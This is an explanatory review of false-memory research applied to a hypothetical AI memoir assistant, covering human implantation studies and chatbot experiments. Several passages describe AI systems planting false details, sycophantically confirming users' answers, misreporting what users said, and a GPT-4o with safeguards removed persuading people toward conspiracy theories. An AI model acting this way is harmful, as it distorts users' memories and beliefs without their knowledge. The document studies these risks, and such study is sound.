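People can believe that an event happened to them without remembering it. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) give the example of being born in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*. People can also keep a recollection after they stop believing the event happened. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget could clearly picture a man trying to snatch him from his pram in Paris while his nurse fought the man off. When Piaget was about 15, the nurse confessed that she had made the story up, but as an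 adult he could still see the scene. Mazzoni, Scoboria and Harvey reported in *Nonbelieved Memories* (2010) that about a fifth of the people they surveyed had at least one memory of an event they no longer believed had happened. If someone told Ruth that the assistant had invented the detail about the car, she might stop believing it and still picture the fogged windows.

### Lost in a shopping centre

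In 1995, Loftus and Pickrell tested whether suggestion could give people a memory of an entire event. They gave 24 people four stories about their childhood, all supposedly from an older relative. One story, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. By the end of the study, six people reported remembering all or part of the invented event.

*Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people. A parent or other older relative supplied the true stories and said that, as far as they knew, the participant had never been lost in a shopping centre. Participants read all four stories and wrote down what they remembered. They then discussed the stories in two video interviews, one to two weeks apart. The interviewers asked open questions, pressed for more detail and encouraged people who remembered nothing to imagine what might have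 happened.

The researchers counted a memory as full if someone clearly remembered the event, and as partial if they remembered some part of it. Speculation alone did not count. 15 per cent of participants had a false memory when they first wrote about the event, 19 per cent at the first interview and 35 per cent at the second. Their recall of true events also rose, from 75 to 87 per cent. Repeated questioning may have produced both increases, but no group skipped the first interview, so we can't tell from this study how much the questioning contributed.

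The result depends heavily on who decides whether a person remembers.

| Measure at the end of the study | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Researchers judged that they had a full or partial memory | 35% |
| Researchers judged that they had a full memory | 8% |
| They said they remembered the event | 14% |
| They said they did not remember it but believed it had happened | 52% |
| Told that one story was fake, they picked a true one | 15% |

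Two-thirds of the participants said they remembered the event or believed it had happened, and most of these had only the belief. That belief was reasonable given the evidence they had. An adult whose mother says they got lost at the age of five has good reason to believe her, so explaining the belief doesn't require a theory of unstable memories.

Participants also gave up the belief easily. When the researchers revealed that one of the stories was fake, 85 per cent correctly chose the shopping centre. This figure may understate the strength of the false memories, because many of the true stories were family favourites and participants could find the fake one by elimination. But even those whom the researchers judged to have a false memory were much less willing to testify in court about it than about the true events, at 3.5 against 6.7 on a ten-point scale. *Unringing the bell*, a follow-up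 to the study, describes the full explanation given to participants as a successful way of retracting the false memories and beliefs.

Murphy and colleagues also showed extracts from the interviews to 1,006 people online, without warning them that some of the events were invented. Readers judged the event to be real 70 per cent of the time when the speaker claimed to remember being lost, and 58 per cent of the time when the speaker neither remembered nor believed it. Ruth's children may therefore believe a story in the memoir that Ruth doubts, especially if the finished text leaves out her hesitation.

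Other researchers have implanted memories of stranger events. Scoboria and colleagues collected transcripts from eight studies with 423 participants. The events invented for these studies included a hot-air balloon ride, a spilled punch bowl at a wedding and trouble with a teacher. Because the studies had defined a false memory in different ways, the team recoded every transcript using a single scheme. To count as a memory, a report had to show at least moderate acceptance of the event, some mental imagery and some detail beyond the suggestion.

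On this definition, 30.4 per cent of participants formed a false memory. Another 23 per cent accepted the event to some degree but did not meet the criteria for remembering it. A further 10.4 per cent described vivid images of the event but denied remembering it. Their descriptions of the balloon ride could have passed for memories, but they had worked out that the images came from their imagination.

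The measured rate of false memories can change greatly when researchers recode participants' reports. In 2015 Shaw and Porter reported that 70 per cent of their participants had formed a false memory of committing a crime as a teenager. According to Loftus and colleagues, a later analysis of the same data classified 26 per cent as having false memories and 43 per cent as having false beliefs. By that count, most of the people who had seemed to remember a crime only believed they had committed one, though even a false belief would be serious if they told the police.

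### How much of a memory is enough

In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews (2016) argue that psychologists have exaggerated how easy it is to implant memories. They count a memory as full only if the person has a recollection, usually with images, and is confident that it shows what really happened. In the implantation studies they reviewed, an average of 47 per cent of participants had some recollection, however vague. Only 15 per cent had what looked like a full memory, and Brewin and Andrews suspect the true figure is lower, because participants often rate their own memories as weaker than researchers do.

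Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, reply that nobody should treat 15 per cent as an upper limit. In a typical study, a graduate student meets a volunteer a few times over a week or two, and the memories grow richer with each interview. Nash and colleagues expect more sessions to produce more false memories. They also point out that 15 per cent would be a lot of people. Post-traumatic stress disorder, which is not considered rare, affects an estimated 6.8 per cent of American adults at some point in their lives.

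Andrews and Brewin (2016) answer in *False Memories and Free Speech* that the procedure is much stronger than it sounds. The researchers lie about the account of a parent who was there at the time, and some studies add a doctored photograph. Andrews and Brewin suspect that this deception, combined with pressure to remember, produces most of the effect.

Andrews and Brewin reopened the dispute in *Lost in the Mall* by reanalysing the transcripts of the 43 people whom Murphy and colleagues had judged to have false memories. They looked for six core details of the invented story, including being lost, crying and meeting an elderly woman who helped. According to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025), these people recalled an average of one and a half details with any confidence, and 30 per cent recalled none. Of the full memories, 20 per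 cent did not include being lost, and neither did 58 per cent of the partial ones. That leaves about 22 people who recalled being lost, or 18 per cent of the whole sample, close to the 14 per cent who said they remembered the event.

*Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, a review written for expert witnesses, reports that about half of the 43 described something similar that might really have happened to them, such as getting lost somewhere else. Andrews and Brewin concluded that only 4 per cent of the sample had formed a false memory. Wade and colleagues object in *Still Lost in the Mall* that people reconstruct their memories, so false ones should be expected to contain fragments of real experience.

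Both sides have a point, but the objection from Wade and colleagues matters more for memoirs. If Ruth's parents once quarrelled at her aunt's house and she comes to remember the quarrel as happening at the lake, she has a false memory of the lake, although the quarrel was real. The details missing from Murphy's transcripts matter a great deal to a court, because a witness who can't say that she was lost has little to testify about. The disagreement also matters less for premise 4 than it appears to, because people can act on a belief without a memory to support it.

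### What an assistant has and lacks

Recall-prompting assistants share several features that strengthen implantation, including the use of personal detail. In a study by Desjardins and Scoboria that Brewin and Andrews review, researchers told students that they had once put slime in a teacher's desk. When the story included details from the student's own life, 68 per cent reported some recollective experience of the event, compared with 36 per cent when it did not. An assistant that has asked Ruth about her childhood for a month has such details, including the names of her teachers, her brother and the dog.

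Written stories may also work better than pictures. Garry and Wade suggested a childhood balloon ride to some people with a short narrative and to others with a doctored photograph. Afterwards, 82 per cent of those who read the narrative reported some images or memories of the ride, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw the photograph. This may be because readers of a story supply images from their own past, whereas a photograph fixes what the event looked like. In the pooled analysis by Scoboria and colleagues, the rate of false memories reached 46.1 per cent when the suggestion included personal information and an imagination exercise but no photograph.

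Talking about real events may also help a false memory form. Brewin and Andrews quote Hyman and Pentland's observation that people who brought up related facts about themselves in early interviews were more likely to have a false memory by the end. We would expect this if true memories, like Ruth's of the lake, provided material for false ones. But the participants chose what to talk about, and people who connect a suggestion to their own lives may already be more inclined to accept it.

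An assistant usually lacks the most powerful part of the procedure, the word of someone who was there. Studies of imagination inflation show how much difference this makes. People imagine a childhood event that they think probably didn't happen, such as breaking a window with their hand, but nobody tells them that it did. Later they rate its likelihood again. According to Brewin and Andrews, imagining the event usually raised the rating by no more than one point on an eight-point scale compared with not imagining it, and people still thought the event unlikely. If Ruth's assistant only asked her to picture her parents quarrelling, she would probably still believe that they hadn't.

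However, an assistant can instead cite what the user supposedly said. Loftus and colleagues describe a method called blind implantation, which Otgaar and colleagues introduced in 2022. Participants went through a list of childhood events and indicated that they had never lost their swimming trunks. Later, the researchers gave them a list of events they had supposedly reported experiencing, which included losing their trunks. Between 9 and 30 per cent of participants then falsely remembered this happening, although no relative had vouched for it and the researchers had misled them only about their own earlier answers.

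An assistant working from its own draft could accidentally make the same false claim by telling Ruth she had mentioned her mother waiting in the car. She might see no reason to doubt a record of her own words.

### Asparagus and egg salad

The best-known experiments on whether false memories change behaviour are about food. People answer questions about their tastes and eating history. Researchers later give them a personal profile, supposedly produced by a computer, that contains a false detail, such as that they loved asparagus as children or that strawberry ice cream once made them ill. The profile is a simpler version of the insights a journaling app generates about someone's life from their entries.

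In one study that Brewin and Andrews review, a false profile made people who had doubted that they once loved asparagus more confident that they had. Their confidence rose by 2.6 points on the eight-point scale, compared with 0.2 points for people not given the false profile. The effect on memory was smaller, with 22 per cent of those given the false profile saying they remembered loving asparagus, against 12 per cent of the others. Average confidence also stayed in the lower half of the scale, so the false profile had weakened people's doubts but had not, on average, convinced them that they had loved asparagus.

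The effect depended on the food. When researchers told people that chocolate chip cookies had made them ill, their belief that this had happened fell slightly, perhaps because they had eaten too many cookies without trouble to accept the claim. The suggestion worked better with peach yoghurt. Among participants given personal feedback that it had made them ill, 19 per cent claimed to remember the illness, compared with 2 per cent of those given no such feedback.

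Some of these studies found small effects on how much of a food people ate in the laboratory. In 2015 Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold combined eight food studies with 1,369 participants. According to Murphy and colleagues, the combined results showed that believing the event had happened was enough to change what people intended to eat, whether or not they remembered it. In a 2008 study, Geraerts and colleagues falsely suggested to people that egg salad had made them ill in childhood. Those who came to believe it avoided egg salad sandwiches both soon afterwards and four months later.

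This is the most direct support for premise 4. But comparing people who accept a suggestion with people who reject it can mislead, because the experimenters did not assign who would believe it. Someone who already finds egg salad slightly unpleasant may be quicker to accept that it once made them ill, and would eat less of it anyway. Comparing everyone who received the feedback with everyone who did not avoids this problem, and shows smaller effects.

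Beliefs about food are also very different from beliefs about a parent. People lose nothing by changing their minds about egg salad, and few have strong evidence either way. Ruth's opinion of her mother rests on decades of birthdays, phone calls and arguments, and a memory of one afternoon in a car adds little to that. A false memory should have more influence where the person has little else to go on, as with a grandparent who died early or a school she attended for one term.

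### Being told what you used to think

An assistant that stores conversations keeps the user's opinions as well as events. If it misreports an opinion, the user may adopt the false version. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested something similar in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They asked 140 people for their views on political issues, secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position, and showed participants the altered answers as if they were their own. Some participants only had to confirm each answer, while others also had to explain their reasons.

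Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again, their views had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had explained their supposed reasons for those answers. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people.

These participants defended a position that they mistakenly thought they already held, without anyone else arguing with them. Part of the effect is self-persuasion, since people who think up reasons for a view often become more favourable to it. But people who only confirmed the false answers also shifted, so the mistaken belief about their earlier opinion seems to have had some influence by itself. If an assistant wrongly reminded Ruth that she had called her mother distant, and then asked her why she felt that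 way, it would combine the false reminder with self-persuasion.

Selective recall may also affect belief without any false report. Vlasceanu and Coman (2018), in *Mnemonic Accessibility Affects Statement Believability*, had people listen to a speaker who repeated some statements from a larger set. The listeners came to believe the repeated statements more. If the speaker left out a related statement, they came to believe it less, whether or not it was accurate. Moderately held beliefs changed most.

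This extends the forgetting described by Stone and colleagues from memories to beliefs. What comes to mind easily tends to seem true, and what people struggle to recall may seem doubtful. If Ruth's assistant kept returning to the missed school concerts, she might find it easier to believe that her father was unreliable. But the experiment concerned factual statements, not judgements about people, so nobody can infer from it how large such an effect would be.

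### The same facts with a new meaning

Unlike all of this, reappraisal doesn't require anyone to get a fact wrong. In *Finding Positive Meaning in Memories of Negative Events Adaptively Updates Memory* (2021), Speer, Ibrahim and colleagues had people recall bad experiences from their own lives and then focus on something positive about them. A week later, these people felt more positive emotion when they recalled the events, and they described them differently. The change was still present after two months.

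In further experiments, the effect appeared only if people had first been reminded of the event, and it appeared after 24 hours but not after one hour. Speer and colleagues took this as a sign of reconsolidation. The timing fits that theory, but ordinary practice may also contribute by making the good side of an event easier to recall. A changed account also isn't necessarily less accurate. Someone who describes an accident and now also mentions the friend who drove her home may be giving a fuller account than before.

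This makes reappraisal the most reliable way for an assistant to change how a memory affects someone, and the hardest to object to, since people often want it. It can still do harm. *Controlling unwanted memories* points out that bad memories protect people by reminding them what to avoid. Suppose a friend borrowed money from Ruth and never repaid it. If an assistant helps her see the loan as proof of her generosity, she may feel better and lend to the friend again, even though she remembers every fact correctly.

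Reappraisal can also go in the other direction. An assistant could describe Ruth's week at the lake as an example of a mother avoiding her family, and Ruth might accept this as an insight. Whether she has learned or lost something depends on whether the interpretation is fair, and comparing transcripts with facts cannot settle that.

### The dispute over recovered memories

The nearest real case to a recall-prompting assistant is a therapist who asks about the same part of a client's past for months. In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists believed that their clients' problems came from childhood sexual abuse that the clients had repressed, or pushed out of conscious memory. They used methods such as hypnosis and guided imagery to try to recover the memories. Some clients came to remember abuse and broke with their families or took their parents to court. Loftus and other psychologists feared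 that therapists were creating some of these memories, and this concern led to the shopping mall study.

Nash and colleagues regard the experiments as a weak imitation of such therapy, in which the client is often distressed and looking for an explanation, the therapist has authority, and the sessions continue for far longer than any experiment. They cite cases of people who remembered abuse and later concluded that their memories were false. *False memories in forensic psychology* similarly argues that if a few interviews can produce a memory, it would not be surprising for a client who spends very many sessions searching for one to eventually find one.

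Andrews and Brewin reply that many people seem to have recovered memories of abuse before entering therapy, or without suggestive techniques. A therapist can insist that something happened but, unlike a parent, can't claim to have been there. Andrews and Brewin also warn that exaggerating the danger of false memories may lead courts to dismiss people who really were abused. The published experiments can't show which memories are true, because researchers can't ethically implant a memory of abuse, and families rarely have independent records of what happened.

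The two sides agree about more than their language suggests. Brewin and Andrews accept that some therapists have used inappropriate methods. They would worry most when a trusted figure makes an event seem plausible, encourages the client to imagine it using personal details, and then accepts whatever comes up without question. An assistant can do all of this. It may say that a user's anxiety is common among people with cold mothers, ask the user to picture home after school, and then sycophantically praise the answer as an important realisation instead of questioning it.

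But the therapists in the dispute also had a theory about what their clients would find. They kept looking until they found it, and they had a reason to treat each failed search as further evidence of repression. A general assistant has no such theory unless its makers or user provide one. The risk is therefore probably highest for users who already suspect that something happened to them and ask the assistant to help them remember it.

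### What deserves the name "belief editing"

"Belief editing" is a fair term when a system gives someone a false belief about what happened to them, or about what they used to think, and they then reason from it. A wrong detail that changes nothing else is a memory error. A new interpretation that Ruth can consider and reject is closer to advice, even if it is bad advice.

The evidence for belief editing in this sense is better than the evidence for vivid false memories, because many more people in these studies came to believe in an event than to remember it. But "editing" implies more precision than anyone has achieved. The same suggestion convinced some participants and not others, and researchers could not predict whom it would convince. They usually succeeded by lying about what a parent, a computer or the participants themselves had said. That looks more like giving people false evidence,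 which can mislead them about almost anything, than like rewriting a reopened memory.

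## Experiments on AI systems and false memories

In the experiments described so far, researchers prepared the false details themselves, for example as a recap of a television episode or a story from a relative. Since 2024, they have also tested what happens when an AI system gives people false details. These experiments are closer to Ruth's situation, but in most of them the researchers planted the false details in the AI system's output, and the memories they tested were usually only minutes old.

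### A robbery and a police chatbot

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran the first such test with a chatbot based on a large language model and reported it in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. The lead author, Samantha Chan, is not the Chan who tested recall with episodes of *24*. Two hundred people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop, then played Pac-Man for another two and a half minutes.

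The researchers then divided the participants into four groups of 50. One group answered no questions at this stage. Another filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. For example, one question, about a security camera, mentioned in passing that the robbers had come by car, when they had walked. A third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot that went straight on to the next one after each answer. The last group got them from a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to treat the five false details as true, so it confirmed answers that agreed with them and usually elaborated.

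After another short break, everyone answered 25 new questions, including whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car. They used a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and any answer on the "yes" side about one of the five false details counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 answered the same questions again. The table shows the average number of false memories out of five.

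| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written questions | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 chatbot that confirmed false details | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The paper says at one point that the GPT-4 chatbot misled 36.4 per cent of users, but that figure is the share of false details that people accepted, an average of 1.82 out of five. The share of people who accepted at least one false detail can't be lower than this and was probably much higher. The two shares would be equal only if 36.4 per cent of people had accepted all five details and everyone else none, and the scores would then have been about twice as spread out as they were. People who were asked no misleading questions also accepted 10.8 per cent of the details, so the chatbot added about 26 percentage points.

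### Questions, chat and confirmation

Comparing the groups shows roughly where the extra false memories came from. The misleading written questions added 0.54 false memories (about 42 per cent of the total increase of 1.28), asking them in a chat added another 0.26 (20 per cent), and the confirming replies added 0.48 (38 per cent). The 0.26 difference between the written questions and the scripted chatbot was not statistically significant.

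The largest part of the increase therefore required no AI. It is an ordinary misinformation effect, with a Cohen's d of about 0.64, close to the average of 0.735 in the pooled analysis of fifty years of research. This figure does not isolate the effect of the false details, because the comparison group answered no questions. A group that answered 25 accurate questions would have shown how much of the 0.54 came from being questioned about the robbery.

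The 0.26 for the chat format may be due to chance, or to authority, because the researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. Chat can also help witnesses when it contains no false details. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) tested a chatbot that asks witnesses a short series of questions and stores their answers. Ten minutes after witnessing an event, two-thirds of the 90 participants gave a brief account to either ChatCharlie or a person, and the rest gave none. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in detail. People who had used ChatCharlie recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 38 for those who had given no early account, and made about as many errors (6.6 and 6.0). The experiment did not test whether the early questions also made people more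 suggestible, because nobody gave them false details afterwards.

The 0.48 for the confirming replies is the most relevant figure for an assistant like Ruth's, but it is imprecise. Judging by the averages and spreads in the paper, the true difference could plausibly be from about zero to about one false memory. If it were 0.48, a repeat with 50 people per group would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Researchers would need about 110 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

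Samantha Chan and colleagues describe sycophancy as a critical factor in this effect. Some replies were sycophantic, since the chatbot praised people for noticing things that were not in the video. But when one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo. A sycophantic chatbot would probably have agreed with the doubt. The researchers tested a chatbot that claimed to have evidence for the false details even when the user disagreed, which is more like the relative's account in the shopping centre studies than like flattery. If Ruth said she wasn't sure her mother had been in the car, a sycophantic assistant would probably delete the sentence.

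The replies also placed each false detail in a small story. After someone agreed that there was a car, the chatbot might say that the camera had probably filmed it and that the footage could help the police. LaPaglia and Chan found that people who had recalled a film became more suggestible when the false detail was part of a story, and the same thing may have happened here. But the replies also repeated the detail, claimed evidence for it and often praised the user, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

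The team also reports that people who used the GPT-4 chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the comparison group, but part of this difference reflects the higher number of false memories among chatbot users. Confidence in each false memory was scored from one to three, yet the comparison group's average was only 0.475. An average below one is possible only if it includes zeros for cases in which people had no false memory. A group with more false memories would therefore have a higher average even if its members were no more confident in each one.

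The measure of false memories has a similar problem. The correct answer to all five key questions was "no", so anyone who became more willing to say "yes" would appear to have more false memories. Someone who chose five on the seven-point scale might also have had only a vague sense that there had been a car, which Brewin and Andrews would not count as a full memory.

### A week later

The number of false memories in the GPT-4 group barely changed over a week, from 1.82 to 1.84. Samantha Chan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the false memories were stable. However, the number in the comparison group nearly doubled, from 0.54 to 1.02, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 1.28 to 0.82. The gap between the GPT-4 group and the people who had answered written questions shrank from 0.74 to 0.38 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap between the GPT-4 and scripted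 chatbot groups was not significant after a week either.

The test on the first day may explain the rise in the comparison group. No one had told these people that the robbers had a car or a tattoo, but the test had asked whether they had seen these things. By the following week, a tattoo may have seemed familiar because of that question, while their memory of the video had faded. If so, the test had made the same suggestions to the comparison group, but more weakly. A better design would have tested some people only after a week.

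Individual memories may also have changed even though the average was stable. A participant could have stopped believing there was a car and started believing there was a tattoo without changing the total. The team has published its data, so other researchers could check this. For premise 3, the experiment is evidence of a lasting difference of 0.82 false memories out of five between people who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot and people who answered no questions before the first test. It does not show that the AI's replies had a lasting effect beyond that of misleading questions on a form.

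### Discussing an article

A later experiment separated the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of false information. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) asked 180 people to read an article. Before a memory test, some read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading chatbot slipped small false claims into the conversation.

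The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them further. This difference is relevant to journaling apps, which offer both summaries and conversations. The chatbot may have had a larger effect because the conversation held people's attention for longer or exposed them to false claims more often. Closer attention had a similar effect in Gordon and Thomas's experiments. The honest chatbot group is also an important comparison because its members discussed the article without hearing anything false. The witness experiment had no such group.

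The researchers concluded that the misleading material also made people less confident in their accurate memories, but in the witness experiment, confidence in true memories was about the same in every group. An assistant that weakened true memories as well as adding false ones would be more worrying, but the two experiments had conflicting results on whether this happens.

PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* points out that the researchers tested people's memory immediately, that the article they read had no particular relevance to their lives, and that they had no other sources to compare it with. The groups were also small, averaging 36 people each. People may also be readier to accept a chatbot's mistake about an article they have read than a mistake about their own childhood.

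Pataranutaporn makes a broader claim in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie — it can make you believe it*. He argues that you don't need to fake a newspaper's website if you can convince people that they once read something on the real one, because "people don't usually question their own memory". This is a fair description of how people treat details that seem harmless, but it is too strong as a general rule. The woman who talked to the AI version of her grandmother questioned her memory, and so did the people who had vivid images of a balloon ride but denied remembering it. Ruth might question her memory if the assistant accused her mother of a crime, but probably not if it said she was in a car.

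### Retouched photographs

Some of the same researchers had already tested images in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024). They showed 200 people 24 photographs, including pictures of a wedding, a trip, politicians and an astronaut. They used twelve of the photographs to measure false memories: four scenes of daily life, four news pictures and four documentary or archive images.

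After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, people saw a second set of pictures, supposedly to give feedback on a photo filter. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw the set after the researchers had altered the 12 test pictures with Photoshop's AI tools, for example by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. The other two groups saw five-second videos that Luma's Dream Machine had made from the original or the altered set. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs, with the important part of each picture masked.

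People who saw the same photographs twice averaged 2.3 wrong answers out of 12, and people who saw altered ones averaged 3.8. People who saw videos made from the original photographs averaged 2.8, and those who saw videos made from the altered ones averaged 4.6. Altering the photographs added about 1.5 false memories for stills and 1.8 for videos. Animating an unaltered photograph made no significant difference.

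The participants had to distinguish two nearly identical sets of pictures they had seen within minutes of each other, so source confusion is a likely explanation. They could answer "unsure", which makes guessing less of a problem than in the witness experiment. All four groups saw a label saying that the second set was enhanced, so the study can't show whether the label helped.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues are more concerned about people's own photographs. They imagine someone who improves a picture with AI, forgets doing so, and later remembers the day as the picture shows it. Their experiment didn't test this, because participants saw photographs of other people's lives and took the memory test in the same session. But the possibility matters for Ruth, who might use an old photograph to check whether her mother was in the boat. If AI had filled in a damaged corner of the picture, she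 could be checking one AI system's guess against another's.

### Whose idea was it?

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) studied how well people remember which parts of a text came from an AI system. They gave 184 people eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five ideas on each, every idea just a few words long. For half the problems, people worked alone, and for the other half they took their ideas from a chatbot running GPT-4.1-mini. They then expanded each idea into a sentence, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot.

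About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
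|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Self | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Self | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written their own sentence about an AI's idea, they believed more often than not that the idea was theirs, which is worse than guessing at random. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything alone, and it did not predict whether they were right.

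The test design probably contributed to this result. Participants saw the sentence but not the original idea, so they could assume that whoever wrote the sentence also had the idea. That assumption is right only when both came from the same source, which roughly matches the pattern in the table. A statistical model that separates memory from guessing estimates that people remembered an idea's source only 39 per cent of the time, so their high scores when the AI had done everything don't necessarily mean that they remembered its involvement well. Many participants said that they used the writing style as a clue.

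Ruth could use the same shortcut. But if she disliked the assistant's sentence about the car and rewrote it in her own words, she would remove the style that might have reminded her where the detail came from, even though rewriting seems like a sensible way to take control of the memoir. She would then be in the same position as the people who were right only 37.7 per cent of the time.

People also made the opposite mistake. When they had supplied the idea and the AI had written the sentence, they wrongly said the AI had contributed to the idea 36 per cent of the time. Most of Ruth's memoir was written this way, with the assistant putting her memories into prose. If she learned that the assistant had invented the car, she might start to suspect that it had invented the tin roof too.

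People also claimed to have worked on sentences they had never seen. They did this with 39 per cent of the new sentences about problems they had worked on and 18 per cent of those about unfamiliar problems. The researchers had put distinctive names into the new sentences about familiar problems, which should have made them easier to recognise as new. The familiar subject seems to have been enough to make many of these sentences feel familiar.

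None of this shows that people would mistake an AI's sentence for an event in their lives. Zindulka and colleagues studied proposals about plastic waste, not memories of events, and never asked whether anything had happened. Ruth could forget who wrote the sentence about the car and still realise that she has no memory of seeing her mother there, though she would have lost one reason to doubt the sentence.

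### Recent memories and older models

Neither chatbot experiment tests reconsolidation. The false details began a few minutes after the video in the witness study, and in the same session as the reading in the article study, so the memories were probably still consolidating. Neither study compared people who recalled the material before hearing a false detail with people who did not. The studies therefore provide evidence for premise 2, that what an assistant says can change a memory, but not for premise 1, that recall makes the memory easier to change.

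*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) used a longer delay with AI-written text. In the study, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report on it that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident and affected how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. This result alone doesn't show that reconsolidation was responsible.

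The participants in the chatbot studies weren't remembering their own lives either. This could bias the results in either direction, because people know their own pasts better than they know a silent video, but memories of a childhood holiday are much older. A police chatbot can also plausibly claim to have evidence about a robbery, whereas Ruth's assistant has only what she has told it about the lake.

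The studies also used older models, GPT-4 in the witness study and GPT-4.1-mini in the co-writing study, which much stronger models have since replaced. No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the witness experiment with a 2026 model. A newer model might write more convincing replies, or it might refuse to confirm details that appeared false. In the witness study, though, the researchers' instructions largely determined what the chatbot said, so the choice of model may matter less than how an assistant behaves without such instructions.

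The nearest follow-up, *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery and, 15 minutes later, had them write a witness statement with GPT. Part of the study compared a default version of GPT with one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. People using the default version developed their own ways of working with it, and some asked it for details they might have missed. They also judged the intruder more harshly. With the protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their actual recall more closely. The study was small and had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show whether GPT made anyone's memory worse. It does show that users may invite a model to fill gaps in their memories, even when the model isn't set up to mislead them.

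The harm an ordinary assistant does depends on how many false details it introduces and how many of them people come to remember. Nobody has measured either number for a memoir assistant. In the witness study, the GPT-4 group accepted about 16 percentage points more of the false details after a week than the comparison group did. If the same figure applied to memoirs, six invented details in a chapter would produce about one lasting false memory. The figure for memoirs could easily be lower, because the study's chatbot claimed to have evidence, or higher, because Ruth can reread her chapter for years.

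A better experiment could start with events that researchers can check, as St. Jacques and Schacter did with their museum tours. Some weeks later, half the participants would describe the event to a current assistant and half would talk to it about something else. Everyone would then read an account of the event, either accurate or with a few harmless errors. After another month, the researchers would ask what had happened and where each detail had come from. If people who had just described the event were more likely to remember the errors as true, recall would have made them more suggestible. Another group could use the assistant with no special instructions, so researchers could count the errors it introduced by itself.

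## Does recall make AI persuasion stronger?

If a company wanted Ruth to think of her mother as distant, its assistant could argue that she was. Premise 5 is that working through Ruth's memories would achieve something that argument would not. Nobody has compared the two directly, but researchers have measured how much AI systems change people's views by argument alone, and one team has tested a chatbot built around recall.

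### How far an argument moves people

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Many chose the assassination of John F. Kennedy or the origins of COVID-19. Participants rated how likely the theory was to be true from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory in a short text conversation, and participants rated the theory again.

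The researchers ran the experiment once with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed, once with the standard version, and once with the standard version instructed to use only accurate arguments. The table shows the average change in belief.

| Version of GPT-4o | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
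| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 |

The model was about as good at spreading doubtful beliefs as at correcting them when it was not told to be accurate. When it was told to be accurate, it often failed to argue for the theory at all, and was less convincing when it did. It still raised belief in the theory somewhat, largely by presenting true facts selectively.

The researchers then told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have misled them, and had another copy of the model rebut the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, leaving people a little more sceptical than when they arrived. This is reassuring, but the correction came within minutes. Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it, because the researchers could not ethically leave them in place.

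Evidence on how long AI persuasion lasts comes from studies of political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained a month after GPT-4o had argued with people about British politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. Those who had talked to an AI had originally moved 12.9 points towards its position, and 1.9 points of that remained.

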